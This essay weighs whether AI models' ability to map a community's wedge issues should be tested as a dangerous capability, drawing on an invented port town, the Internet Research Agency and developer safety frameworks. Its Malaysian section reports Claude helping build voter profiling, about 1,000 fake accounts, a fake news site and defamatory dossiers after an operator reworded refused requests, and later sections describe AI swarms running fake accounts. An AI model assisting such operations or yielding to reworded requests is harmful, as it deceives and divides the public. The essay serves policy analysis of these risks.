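# Evaluating whether AI models can map a community's wedge issues and fault lines

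## Wedge issues, fault lines and what a model is asked to do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a community: which groups live there, what they argue about, and which arguments might divide allies. A good answer would help a mediator, a reporter or a council candidate, but also someone who wanted to turn the community's members against one another. AI developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Whether they should also test for this ability, and how they could do so safely, are open questions.

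Vellmouth, an invented port of 30,000 people, shows what such an answer would contain. Dock workers' families and the congregations of several strict chapels live on the north bank of its river, and commuters who work in a city an hour away live on the south bank. A party called the Harbour List holds 11 of the 19 council seats, six from dock neighbourhoods and five from chapel ones, and its voters want the port to stay in public hands. The Enterprise List holds the eight southern seats and wants to lease the port to a private operator. Then a ferry company asks to sail on Sundays. The dock families want the extra shifts, which pay double, but the chapels want the port shut on the Sabbath. The Harbour List has no policy on Sunday sailings, and its leaders would prefer to avoid the issue.

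A map of divisions describes a population's groups, the issues that divide them and how strongly each issue divides them. For Vellmouth it might look like this, with invented figures for the share of each group in favour.

| Proposal | Dock families (north) | Chapel congregations (north) | Commuters (south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the port in public ownership | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Fund free buses from a property tax | 80% | 75% | 20% |
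| Allow ferries on Sundays | 85% | 10% | 55% |
| Allow dogs on the beach | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Port ownership and bus fares divide one bank from the other. Sunday ferries split the north bank in half. The issue of dogs on the beach divides every group almost evenly, and no alliance in the town depends on it.

### Wedge issues

Sunday sailing is a wedge issue, which is an issue that splits a group or coalition whose members otherwise agree. Almost any large party has wedge issues. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, a founding text on how social conflicts become party systems, Lipset and Rokkan (1967) describe most parties that aspire to a majority as conglomerates. Their member groups differ on a wide range of issues but stay together because they dislike the other camps more than they dislike each other.

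*Exploiting the cracks* (van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, 2014) defines a wedge issue as one that does not fit the main line of conflict in a party system, which in most rich democracies runs from left to right, and that can cause division within a governing party or between coalition partners. Its main example is European integration, which caused deep tension within large parties on both the left and the right.

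A badly fitting issue is so dangerous to a coalition partly for a mathematical reason. Once people care about two unrelated questions, any majority has to include some who disagree on at least one of them, and no platform can beat every possible rival. Suppose that both northern groups in Vellmouth care more about Sundays than about who owns the port. The Harbour List can then lose whether it backs Sunday ferries or opposes them. If it backs them, the Enterprise List can offer the chapels a private lease that requires Sunday closing, and the chapels' five seats plus its own eight make 13 of 19. If the Harbour List opposes them, the Enterprise List can offer the dock families a private lease with Sunday shifts and win 14. This result depends on the assumption about what each group cares about most, which the percentages in the table do not settle.

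In *The Persuadable Voter*, which deals mainly with the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, the political scientists D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields study wedge issues from the voter's side. In passages quoted in the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, they define persuadable voters as "partisans who disagree with their party on a personally important policy issue". By their analysis, such people made up roughly a quarter of the voting public in 2004. They also found that candidates use divisive issues more when they know more about voters' preferences and can aim their messages narrowly. That finding is directly relevant to AI models, which could make such information cheaper, although Hillygus and Shields were studying campaigns with large budgets and their own data. A reviewer of the book at Good Authority, a political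 science site, remarks that campaigns can just as easily use narrow targeting to shore up their own side.

Wedge issues also carry risks for the parties that use them. Van de Wardt and colleagues looked at 215 parties in 14 Western European countries between 1984 and 2010 and found that only parties that had never governed exploited dissent within governing parties. Parties that expected to need coalition partners in the future held back. A real wedge issue may therefore leave little trace in public debate, because the large parties have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. A model that has learned about a place from its newspapers and party programmes could miss the issue that matters most. This is an inference from the research on parties, which did not test models.

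### Fault lines and cross-cutting divisions

The river in Vellmouth is a fault line, a boundary between groups that take opposite sides in several disagreements. Boundaries of religion, region or class can also be fault lines. The nearest term in political science is "cleavage". Lipset and Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to four cleavages: between a nation-building centre and the distinct peoples of its periphery, between state and church, between landowners and industrialists, and between employers and workers. They stressed that only a few of a society's many conflicts ever polarise its politics, and that the ranking of these conflicts differs between countries and changes over time. A map of divisions can therefore go out of date.

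*The transformation of cleavage politics* (Kriesi, 1998) counts a difference between groups as a cleavage only when it combines a social division, a shared identity on which people are willing to act, and an organisation that gives the division political expression. A census of Vellmouth would show that renters live in the north and owners in the south, but not whether the people on either bank see themselves as one side of a divide.

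When disagreements line up along one boundary, people on opposite sides tend to have less in common than when the disagreements cut across each other. Suppose residents differ in three ways: whether they rent or own their home, whether they work in town or in the city, and whether they were born in Vellmouth or moved there. For each pair, 90% of northerners have the first trait and 90% of southerners have the second, and the traits are independent within each bank. A northerner and a southerner picked at random then differ on any one trait with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and on all three with probability 0.82³, or about 0.55. If each trait were instead split half and half on both banks, the probability of differing on all three would be 0.5³, or one in eight.

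In the evenly mixed town, divisions are cross-cutting, so people who disagree about bus fares are often allies on another issue. Research on work teams uses the same idea. *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams* describes "faultlines" as strong where several of the members' attributes coincide and weak where the attributes cut across each other. Organisations can also deepen a fault line on purpose. Lipset and Rokkan describe how the Dutch churches built separate schools, unions, sports clubs and newspapers, which shielded their followers from contact with people on the other side.

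Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, used data from more than 100 countries and found that civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to break out, on average, where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such societies find it harder to recruit followers, control them and spread their message within the ethnic group. The study compares countries on an extreme outcome, so it does not show whether an outsider with a good map of a society's fault lines could bring its cross-cutting divisions into alignment.

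Cross-cutting disagreements keep a town from falling into two camps, but they can also serve as wedges that split its coalitions. Sunday sailing cuts across the river, since most commuters agree with the dock families about it, and that is why it can break the Harbour List. People will look for a wedge issue if they want to bring down a governing alliance, and for a fault line if they want lasting hostility between two halves of a population.

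### From naming the groups to advising on their use

A user could ask a model for four kinds of help with Vellmouth, in rising order of concern.

Naming the groups is the mildest. Dock families, chapelgoers and commuters would appear in any decent guide to the town.

Identifying what the groups disagree about requires more knowledge, roughly the information in the table. A good local survey would provide that information, and a researcher could check a model's answer against it.

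Judging which disagreement would split a coalition is much harder. The model has to rule out dogs on the beach, which people disagree about but would not change sides over, and bus fares, which divide the town but unite the Harbour List. It also has to work out that the chapels would leave over Sundays and that the dock families would not give way. A survey alone cannot confirm this prediction, because the split has not happened.

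Advising on use is the most worrying: which group to approach, with what message, at what moment and in whose name.

From here on, "the ability" means the combination of naming, describing and, above all, judging. It does not include advice on use, which a person can build on top of it. A request for such advice often shows what the person intends, but a request for a judgement usually shows much less, because a mediator and a saboteur might word it identically.

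Published work does not always distinguish wedge issues from other disputed issues. *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames* (Burghardt, Chen and Lerman, 2024) uses "wedge issue" to mean any issue on which people hold competing and often incompatible positions. Bus fares in Vellmouth would qualify. Subject experts listed such issues for each of two collections of social media posts, one about the 2022 French election and one about a US–Philippine military exercise. GPT-4 sorted 20,000 posts from each collection into the experts' categories, which included the economy and domestic politics, and a smaller model learned from those labels to sort the rest. This labelling is useful for analysts who study manipulation campaigns, but the experts had already identified the issues, so success at the task is weak evidence that a model could discover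 a wedge issue by itself.

### Where the ability falls in an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape a population's opinions or behaviour. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to covert or deceptive efforts, whoever runs them and whether or not the message is true. If the Enterprise List campaigns openly with an accurate leaflet about Sunday ferries, that is ordinary politics, but printing the same leaflet in the name of a made-up chapel group is an influence operation.

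Such an operation has three broad stages: audience research, content production and distribution. Analysts divide these further. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a reconnaissance stage, in which operators study the people they mean to manipulate, and another for setting up messengers and other infrastructure. The DISARM Foundation maintains an open catalogue of manipulation techniques, modelled on one that cybersecurity teams use for hacking techniques. *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* lists the catalogue's four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Nisos' *The Cyber5 Podcast* lists its tactics in order, with target audience analysis before narratives and content.

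Two entries under audience analysis closely match the ability. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0081.006* is "Identify Wedge Issues", and its *Technique T0081.004* is "Identify Existing Fissures", which operators may use to set groups against each other. The catalogue is good evidence that specialists regard finding divisions as a separate task. Neither entry lists a real incident or a countermeasure, so the catalogue provides no evidence of how often operators do this or how much they gain from it.

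The ability belongs to the research stage, which separates it from three others often discussed with it. One of these is writing propaganda, which concerns content. A model could produce a fluent leaflet about Sunday ferries for someone who already knew that the ferries were the issue to pick. The two abilities overlap. Goldstein and colleagues expect language models to improve the messages of propagandists who lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target, and they note that small slips, such as a misused idiom, have exposed fake accounts. But they count this as an improvement in the quality of the text. They list four things a propagandist needs (a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution and a susceptible audience), and do not include research on the audience.

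Persuading one person in conversation is also a separate task. A chatbot may persuade a chapelgoer by responding to what that person says, without understanding the town as a whole. A model that maps the town very well might still fail to persuade anyone.

Profiling deals with individuals. The University of Arkansas quotes Shields on campaigns that know what car voters drive, where they shop and how often they have voted. A map of divisions needs no names or personal records, so rules that protect personal data may not cover it. But the 2004 Bush campaign sorted likely voters in Michigan into dozens of small segments, and a map that detailed starts to work like a set of profiles.

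### Dangerous capability, uplift and dual use

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could contribute to severe harm. Developers test for such abilities, and a high enough result may trigger safeguards such as tighter security or limits on access. The term describes what a model can do, regardless of what users ask it to do.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A stranger with a search engine and a month of back issues of the local paper might well find out about the Sunday ferries. If the model only saves the stranger an afternoon, the uplift is small, however impressive the answer looks. Uplift also depends on who uses the model. The leader of the Harbour List has worried about the ferries for years and would gain nothing, while a foreign operator who cannot read the local language might gain a great deal.

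A map of a community's fault lines is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A mediator in Vellmouth would want the same map as a saboteur, and might learn from it that the chapels object mostly to sailings during morning services and that the dock families mostly want the money. An afternoon ferry could then satisfy both groups. Much of biology and computer security is also dual use, so a developer can't decide what to do from the label alone.

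There are three positions on a model's ability to map a community's wedge issues and fault lines. One is that it could help cause serious harm to whole populations, so developers should test for it as a dangerous capability. Another is that existing risk categories, together with rules against manipulation and covert campaigns, already cover the harmful uses, so a separate test would add little. The third is that mediators and peacebuilders need the same knowledge to settle disputes, so restricting it could do more harm than good.

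## The case for treating the ability as dangerous

The argument for testing models for this ability has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to divide a population needs to know which of its disagreements would actually split people.
2. Outsiders have found this slow and expensive to learn.
3. A capable model can tell them cheaply, for almost any place.
4. More people can therefore target more communities, including some that nobody would have paid to study before.

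If that is right, and if the harm could be severe, a developer should find out how good a model is at this before releasing it.

Vellmouth shows the need for local knowledge. A stranger who tried to break up the Harbour List over port ownership would only remind the dock families and the chapels why they vote together. Cruder operations need less of it. A firm can sell fake views for a politician's posts without knowing anything about the voters.

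### What the Internet Research Agency had to find out

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes how the company did its research.

According to the indictment, the staff began in about 2014 by following American political groups online. They recorded each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments its posts drew. Four people then applied for US visas, hiding who they worked for, and two received them. One was the Agency's third most senior employee and the other ran data analysis for its American project. In June 2014 the pair spent about three weeks in the country, stopping in nine states. The preparations included cameras, disposable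 phones and a discussion of how to evacuate. Another colleague spent a few days in Atlanta that November.

Even so, the Agency's knowledge of American politics had gaps. In about June 2016, two years after the trip, staff posing as Americans talked online with someone from a grassroots organisation in Texas. From this person they learned to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", meaning states where Republicans and Democrats have roughly equal support. They then began to use the phrase in their own planning. The episode suggests that a large, well-funded team could still miss something basic about a foreign country, which they would have learned at once by asking a model. But they would also have learned it from any American newspaper, so the uplift from a model would have been small on this point.

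The Agency ran pages for groups that were likely to disagree. Its Secured Borders page dealt with immigration, and its Blacktivist page with the Black Lives Matter movement. Two teams of researchers studied the accounts for the US Senate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2018) summary of their reports, the Agency tried to energise conservatives over guns and immigration while undermining Black voters' faith in elections. It also gave some attention to Latinos, Muslims, Christians, gay people, Southerners and veterans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) concluded that most of the Agency's work dealt with divisive social issues rather than the election itself. The Blacktivist page drew 11.2 million engagements on Facebook, though that figure measures attention and doesn't show whether the Agency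 changed anyone's opinions.

Neither the prosecutors nor the senators estimated what the research cost. By July 2016 more than 80 people worked on the American project. The Agency's monthly budget had passed $1.25 million by that September, but it also covered work aimed at Russia and other countries. Much of the labour must have gone into producing content, since the Senate Intelligence Committee counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. A model that wrote those posts and tweets would probably have saved the Agency far more work than one that replaced a three-week trip. The case is good evidence that local knowledge was slow and risky to acquire, but it is weaker evidence that the cost of acquiring it held such operations back.

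### Why cheap research would expose small places

Research may have been a small part of the Agency's expenses because its target was so large. If a town takes nearly as long to understand as a city, research makes up a bigger share of the cost of targeting the town.

Suppose studying any community costs $40,000, fake accounts and messages cost another $1 per resident, and success is worth $2 per resident to whoever is paying. (These figures are invented.) An operation against a city of 300,000 people then costs $340,000 and is worth $600,000. One against Vellmouth, which has 30,000 people, costs $70,000 and is worth only $60,000, so nobody attempts it. If a model cuts the cost of studying a community to $1,000, the Vellmouth operation costs $31,000 and becomes worthwhile. The smallest community worth attacking shrinks from 40,000 residents to 1,000.

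A town council or a trade union also has fewer people watching for manipulation than a national election does. The argument is therefore most convincing for communities that outside operators have so far ignored. It depends on the assumption that the cost of research has kept those operators away. If the main obstacle is getting people to see and believe the messages, cheaper research will change little.

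### The Malaysian platform

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that the operator of a commercial platform had used Claude to build a system that profiled and targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies on the subjects of race, religion and royalty. The operator had gathered census data, electoral data and millions of voter records.

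Claude also helped build and run a network of about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. The site rewrote real articles and published them under invented bylines. The operator also used Claude to work on fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, and to program dashboards that tracked the views and likes the fake accounts produced.

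The people behind the platform presented it as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and for countering disinformation, but in their own documentation they more frankly advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

Claude fully or partly refused some requests. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Anthropic mentions no refusal to work on the constituency profiles. A request to combine census and voting data by district looks much like ordinary campaign work, so a model that judges each request separately may not detect a problem.

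Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread to authentic communities. It put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation has spread. The operator's own dashboards showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

Nobody has publicly identified the customer. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul and reported that the operator had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, apparently without success. Both the company and the regulator deny involvement, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The company says Anthropic has confused it with a similarly named firm, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports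 in *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*. Morden (2026) reported on 23 November, in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, that the regulator's inquiry had stalled while it waited for Anthropic to reply. So far, the only public account of what the model did comes from Anthropic.

### Knowledge or software?

The Malaysian case shows that someone wanted a map of a whole country's divisions and used a model to help make it. It is much weaker evidence that the model knew where the divisions were. Malaysian politicians and journalists already use the shorthand "3R" for race, religion and royalty, so the operator did not need a model to suggest those subjects. Much of the detail about each constituency could have come from the records the operator had collected. Claude's clearest contribution was the software that turned those records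 into a targeting system.

Software can provide uplift too. An analyst who spent one working day on each of the 222 constituencies would need about ten months, and someone would still have to program the system. But software saves this time only where good records exist, such as Malaysia's census and electoral roll. A refugee camp may have neither. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument makes, which is that a model can save research time for someone who already has the data.

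Better evidence would be a conversation in which the operator named a district without supplying any data and the model correctly identified which issue would split a local alliance. Anthropic describes no such conversation, but it published summaries of the case rather than the conversations.

In several of the other influence operations that Anthropic disclosed, the local knowledge seems to have come from people. An operator in Kenya chose the political messages, then asked Claude to turn them into batches of 50 posts. The person who produced fake news for villagers in Bangladesh lived in a rural district there, and a Russian speaker who produced content for the Central African Republic worked in its capital.

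Two of Anthropic's surveillance cases come closer to supporting the argument. In one, a commercial vendor gave Claude social media posts by users in Iran and the Gulf, about 25 at a time. Claude returned each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural, under the vendor's scheme), with a confidence rating for each. Claude was extracting new information about a population from raw text, which could work in places with no survey or voter roll. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

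The other case involved an operator who worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic and was trying to recruit people with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. It also acted as an Arabic-speaking expert, checking the messages for dialect, military terms and the target's psychology. This is Anthropic's clearest example of a model giving an outsider local knowledge. But the operator used that knowledge to approach individuals and did not need to know which issues would split a community.

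These cases show that customers can now buy influence operations aimed at many places. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages, for audiences on six continents, and changed its political position to suit each client. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response. Across all the cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material, so distribution may limit these operations more than knowledge does. The cases cannot show how common such uses are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and saw only what happened on its own service.

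### Swarms that could learn by trial and error

AI systems might also discover a community's divisions without knowing them in advance. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) develops an argument that Schroeder and others made earlier that year. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents, designed for influence operations, that keep their identities over time, coordinate, divide tasks and adapt. Older networks of automated accounts mostly amplify slogans, but a swarm could join a community's online groups, pass for several of its members and adjust its messages to whatever gets a response, with very little human supervision.

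In Vellmouth, a swarm could post about fifty local subjects and track the replies. These might well reveal a division over Sunday ferries, even if the newspapers had never mentioned it. If so, a model could do badly when asked about the town from memory and still work out its divisions after a week in its online groups. A memory test would miss this ability. Counting replies would not be enough, since dogs on the beach could easily start a longer argument than ferries. The swarm would have to detect that people who normally agree had begun to attack each other. This scenario is an inference from how Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm, and they did not test it.

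As of October 2026, they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, describes something close to one. State-backed groups in China and Iran, and two private Israeli firms, used open Chinese models to build agents that ran thousands of fake accounts. US officials told the newspaper that the agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, said it was doing defensive research and that its agents had little success. The summary does not mention agents learning what divided their audiences.

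The use of open models strengthens the case for testing before release. Anthropic could ban the account behind the Malaysian platform, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and AI systems to come before autonomous swarms. In these teams, local-language specialists and influencers would supply context and credibility, while the AI would supply scale, translation and variations on a message. If they are right, models will not replace local knowledge soon, but one local specialist might support a much larger operation. They also point to gaps in training data for African languages, which could weaken both attackers and defenders. "Almost any place" is therefore probably too strong. Yet some of the places that training data covers least also have weak institutions and few independent journalists, so even a mediocre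 map of their fault lines might be enough to do harm.

### "Political strategy" as a dangerous capability

The ability to map a community's fault lines is close to "political strategy", one of nine dangerous capabilities that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists for developers to look for. Others include cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. Shevlane and colleagues define political strategy as the social modelling and planning that an actor would need to gain and use political influence in a setting with many players and a rich social context. They suggest that a model with this capability might score highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations.

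Social modelling of this kind includes most of the ability, because judging what would split a coalition means predicting how its groups would react to each other. Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion and manipulation as a separate capability, so they too distinguish understanding a population from persuading it. But political strategy also includes planning, and the forecasting competitions they mention cover events on a much larger scale than a town. A model could predict elections and treaty talks very well and still lack any information about a town like Vellmouth. A 2021 test of GPT-3 does not fill this gap, since it mainly concerned writing disinformation.

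Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. By that standard, it doesn't matter that most people who ask about Vellmouth are reporters or councillors. The standard depends on the severity of the worst use, and the argument is least complete on that point. Their examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Breaking up a town council falls far short of that. Provoking ethnic violence could reach it, and perhaps hundreds of simultaneous small operations could too, but there is no evidence that the Agency or the Malaysian platform caused harm on that scale.

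## The case that existing risk categories and usage rules are enough

A developer could accept much of that argument and still see no need for a new test. On this view, a society's divisions are public knowledge, and campaign staff, pollsters and reporters study them every day. Harm comes from what a few people do with that knowledge, such as running fake accounts, and a company can catch those people by monitoring how its customers behave. No developer appears to have made this case about mapping divisions. The closest published reasoning comes from OpenAI, which decided in 2025 to stop testing its models for persuasion, a related ability, before release.

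### What is already public

Anyone can find the main fault lines of most countries in a library. Lipset and Rokkan described those of Western Europe in 1967, and the operator of the Malaysian platform could have learned from a newspaper that race, religion and royalty are divisive issues there. If chatbots refused to discuss these divisions, saboteurs would look them up elsewhere, and the refusals would mostly inconvenience students, reporters and council candidates.

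OpenAI applies similar reasoning to much more dangerous knowledge. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws on advanced AI, has three tiers for how much a model could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model in the lowest tier offers little advantage over a search engine, or only minor uplift. It can, for example, collect published information within one field. A model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Its answers might then resemble a conversation with an expert, with details that a non-specialist would struggle to find online.

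OpenAI has no such scale for mapping divisions, but one is easy to imagine. Listing Vellmouth's dock families, chapels and commuters would put a model in the lowest tier. If it worked out that the chapels would leave the Harbour List over Sunday ferries, it would be doing what a well-informed local could do. A stranger can't look that judgement up, because the party's leaders avoid the subject.

The argument from public knowledge is therefore convincing about naming groups and describing their disagreements, but less convincing about judging which disagreement would break an alliance. It also works better for countries than for towns, because scholars and pollsters have studied the politics of most countries for decades. Nobody has surveyed Vellmouth, and the public facts about it may be scattered across years of council minutes.

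### Watching what customers do

A mediator and a saboteur might ask the same question about the Harbour List, but the saboteur has to act on the answer to do any harm. The Malaysian operator's fake accounts, fake news site and fabricated dossiers would each justify a ban, without anyone having to decide how well Claude understood Malaysian voters. A rule against deception also allows an honest leaflet about Sunday ferries.

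A developer that restricts an ability, on the other hand, restricts it for everyone. If a model turned out to be very good at finding wedge issues and its developer trained it to refuse such questions, the council candidate would lose as much as the saboteur. But this is an objection to restricting the ability, and a developer could still test for it. The developer might respond to a high score by watching political uses more closely, without changing the model's answers.

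Relying on conduct has its own drawbacks. Evidence of misuse tends to come late, and the Malaysian operator had time to build a targeting system before Anthropic exposed it. An operator can also get a map from one company's model and write the fake posts with another's, so neither company sees the whole operation. Nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own machines.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

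The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's process for deciding which AI abilities could lead to severe harm, testing for them and setting the safeguards that a model needs. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025 and tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It dropped persuasion. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, perhaps helping to swing elections.

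OpenAI gave two reasons for not treating persuasion as a tracked capability. It thought many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and it pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for tracing where AI content comes from. It also said persuasion did not fit its criteria for tracking, but did not explain which ones persuasion failed.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other measures that were to take over: the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave; limits on political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including finding and disrupting influence operations.

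The specialists Goldman and Kahn consulted disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems get closer to it.

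A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, found the change reasonable. He thought malicious persuasion was difficult to test for before release and that terms of service could deal with it. He described the risk as more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side, but said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its own usage rules.

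The anonymous researcher's points apply at least as well to mapping divisions. A map of Vellmouth's divisions could be used for good or harm about as easily as any knowledge could, and a tester cannot easily confirm a prediction about a split that has not happened. Etzioni's objection is harder to apply to mapping, because it rests on a known trend in persuasion and mapping has no comparable record of results. Bogen's concern is a problem for OpenAI's approach to both persuasion and mapping, since a company that doesn't measure an ability may not notice when its models get close to a dangerous level.

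### Five criteria for a tracked capability

OpenAI treats a capability as a tracked category if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuading someone and mapping a community's divisions are different abilities, so OpenAI's decision on persuasion does not establish whether mapping would meet these criteria.

For a risk to be plausible, someone must be able to identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mapping could lead to such harm if an armed group asked a model which grievance would turn two ethnic groups against each other, then spread rumours about it, and thousands of people died in the resulting violence. The group would still need believable rumours, a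 way to spread them and people willing to kill, but the criterion requires only a pathway, so mapping probably meets it. Mapping probably also meets OpenAI's severity criterion, which requires a plausible threat model that would end in severe harm.

Measurability is more doubtful, because OpenAI must be able to find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A researcher could score a model on whether it picks Sunday ferries over dogs on the beach as the more divisive local issue. But that score would closely track harm only if better maps of a community's divisions led to more damaging operations. They may not if distribution is the main obstacle.

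A risk is net new if people could not bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021. The argument from public knowledge is strongest here, since the Internet Research Agency was exploiting American divisions years before ChatGPT existed. But OpenAI's wording includes outcomes that were impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so an operation against Vellmouth that became affordable only because a model did the research could be net new. Because the baseline is 2021, a developer also could not dismiss the risk by arguing that rival chatbots already draw equally good maps.

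The best reason for leaving mapping out is probably that the criteria are much harder to meet when one outcome has to satisfy all of them. A foreign state that inflames ethnic hatred across a country could cause severe harm, but states could do that without AI. Cheap operations against small towns might be new but would rarely kill anyone.

Some outcomes could still be both new and severe. A poor militia might use a model to find the fault line in a remote district that no intelligence service had studied, and the resulting violence might kill thousands. No such case is known, but OpenAI notes that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred.

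OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable may explain why it excluded persuasion. A harm qualifies if people feel it immediately, or if it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is the only technical ground in the framework for excluding persuasion. The essay also objects to the requirement, arguing that a company should track risks long before they become problems. Whether mapping meets the requirement again depends on the outcome one has in mind. Mistrust between the two banks of a river grows slowly, and residents have time to expose a fake chapel group, but a riot can start within hours, and nobody can undo a death.

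### What the current rules cover

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, whereas OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. Critical capability levels are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions.

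Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. This seems to describe people who interact with the model themselves. The laboratory's manipulation experiments, described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026), likewise measured changes in participants' attitudes.

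Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the level, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas and society could defend itself. This reasoning is similar to OpenAI's criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm, but Google DeepMind uses it to choose a security standard and keeps manipulation on its list.

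Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which apply to significant but less than severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes these levels as a way to manage risks earlier. So far they exist for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could help break up many town councils without causing severe harm would therefore cross no threshold.

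The final version of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported, some members of the European Parliament had complained that the latest draft made testing for threats to democracy voluntary.

OpenAI's governance framework, its public summary of how it follows the code, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. This includes using models for influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI seems to have brought manipulation back into its safety documents because of legal duties, about a year after it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

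This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's capability level, since an influence operation can use a model without its targets ever interacting with it. But OpenAI's framework does not yet set out tiers of risk for manipulation, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. The company writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It believes that monitoring after release may suit many such risks better than testing beforehand.

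The governance framework also has a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Ethnic riots that killed 60 people could therefore count under the governance framework but not the Preparedness Framework. A hundred small operations in a hundred towns would be harder to cover, because each incident might fall far below both figures.

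### A report that no target ever reads

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm gives a model three years of Vellmouth's council minutes and asks which issue is most likely to split the Harbour List, and which group would leave first. The model writes a six-page report that identifies Sunday ferries as the issue and the chapels as the group. The firm's client, who wants a private lease of the port, reads the report and pays two people to invent a chapel group and write its leaflets by hand. Nobody in Vellmouth sees the report or talks to the model.

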